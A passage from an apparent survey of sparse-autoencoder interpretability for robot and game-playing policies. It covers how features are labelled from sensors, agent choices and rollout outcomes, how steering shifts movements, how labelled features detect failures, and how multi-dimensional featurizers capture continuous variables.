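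Larger strengths can change a movement without ruining it. Multiplying one feature of π0.5 by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher on average, and the robot still completed every trial. A feature that the researchers picked at random produced a similar increase of 6.1 cm, so a feature doesn't need a good score for events to give this kind of control.

### Labels from sensors, choices and outcomes

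Ahmed and colleagues returned to a fixed list of true-or-false concepts, but did not need people to label states. The simulator provides labels for whether a simulated robot has touched, grasped or lifted an object. For a real robot, the labels come from the arm's position, sensors in the hand, and object outlines that segmentation models draw in the camera images. A person checked 30 demonstrations and found no errors in these labels.

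Another group of concepts describes what the robot is about to do, such as closing the gripper or moving left. Each movement concept is defined by the sign of the movement along an axis, so the boundary is zero. This avoids an arbitrary threshold but ignores how fast the arm moves.

A feature gets a concept as its label if the concept is true in at least 90% of the cases where the feature is active, and the feature is active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true. The label must also pass this test on new episodes. These limits allow labels that are much too broad, with an IoU as low as about 0.05. They also let common concepts pass by chance. On one task with the real robot, 3,231 random directions passed the test for concepts that hold at every position in the planned movement, such as an open hand. Ahmed and colleagues count these concepts separately.

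On OpenVLA, the autoencoder's features kept labels even on a task the autoencoder was not trained on, while single units kept none. The autoencoder had four times as many features as the layer had units, which gave it more chances to match. But an autoencoder for an untrained copy of OpenVLA had the same advantage and produced no labels.

Single units did better in policies with a separate network for producing actions. In π0.5, they matched 13 to 16 concepts per simulated task, compared with 42 to 53 for the autoencoder's features. Many of the concepts that units matched describe the upcoming movement. Units close to the output, where the network has to produce a few specific numbers, may therefore be easier to label.

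The researchers then held features at 1.5 times their highest recorded strength while the robot was running. On OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the labelled direction from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 movement concepts. On π0.5, the arm moved along the labelled axis but in the opposite direction. Holding a feature that was normally active before movements in one direction reduced the share of those movements from 36% to 6%. The label correctly described when the feature was active, but would have misled anyone who used it to predict the feature's effect.

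Ahmed's team also used the labelled features to explain failures. For example, if the feature for closing the gripper is active before the one for being near the bowl, the policy may have triggered the grasp too early. The features detected failures about as well as the full activations did. The explanations were less reliable and gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases on OpenVLA.

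An agent's own choices can serve as labels too. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to sort shapes into four buckets, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. One of two hidden rules decides which bucket is correct for each shape, and the only feedback the agent gets is whether the game accepts its move. The researchers labelled each decision by the shape and bucket the agent chose.

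Features that were each right at least 80% of the time together covered all decisions for each bucket and 79% of those for each shape. But when any of the selected features for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time, because the features were wrong in different cases. The training also favoured such matches, since the autoencoder had to predict the agent's choices as well as reconstruct its activations.

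Some single features were more informative. One was active at the start of games in which the agent put a circle in bucket 1. That move is correct under only one of the rules, and it succeeded about half the time. Tan and colleagues interpret it as part of a strategy of testing one rule and switching if the game rejects the move.

This source of labels would be available for the lander, which has only four actions. "The agent fires the main engine" is a predicate that needs no threshold. A researcher could use it to find units that are active when the agent brakes, but would still have to determine which velocities and altitudes make it brake.

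In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) matched features of OpenVLA to the outcome of the whole rollout, looking for those most active in rollouts that later failed or succeeded. Of the 30 rollouts with the highest scores for feature 480, 29 failed. A vision-language model then described what the robot was doing when such features became active. In one task, it described the robot's arm moving towards a coffee pot without holding it when feature 480 became active.

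The descriptions distinguished new clips with high activation from others with an average AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions assigned to the wrong features. One description scored 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Outcomes also depend heavily on the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put away a book but only 12% of attempts to put two coffee pots on a stove, so a feature that merely recognised coffee pots would seem to predict failure. Feature 480's top rollouts came from four tasks, which makes it less likely, but not impossible, that the feature merely recognises a task.

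Features can also be sorted without matching them to concepts. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses four measures: how many episodes a feature appears in, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strong it gets. It uses these to separate features that react to the present, features that anticipate later events, and features tied to particular episodes or objects. This can show which features are worth examining, but a person still has to work out what they mean.

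### Continuous variables inside features

A sparse autoencoder can also divide a continuous variable into intervals. Each feature has a single direction, and the sparsity penalty favours having few features active at once. If the variable traces a curve through activation space, the autoencoder tends to cover the curve with several features, each active on one stretch. The boundaries are then learned in training instead of set by a researcher, but someone who looks at the features separately may not notice that they belong to one variable.

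*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces each single direction with a block of several directions, three in most experiments. A block is active or inactive as a whole. Its overall magnitude shows how strongly the feature is present, and its individual numbers can show where the current state lies on the curve. One block in π0.5 varied with the position of the robot's hand in space, although the policy receives only joint angles. Ordinary single-direction features divided similar blocks into separate regions.

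On average, single blocks predicted variables such as hand position, gripper opening and progress through the task better than single ordinary features did. Some advantage is expected because a block provides three numbers and an ordinary feature provides only one.

Blocks were also better for steering in one test on a real robot. The instruction named one object, and the researchers edited features to make the robot put a different object in the basket. This worked in 93.3% of 60 trials with blocks and in 75.0% with ordinary features. But the method was motivated by continuous variables, and the choice between an apple and a banana is not one. The advantage was small when the researchers edited a continuous variable, the position that the robot was reaching for. A single block reproduced 99.7% of the intended change in the planned movement, and a single ordinary feature reproduced 98.2%.
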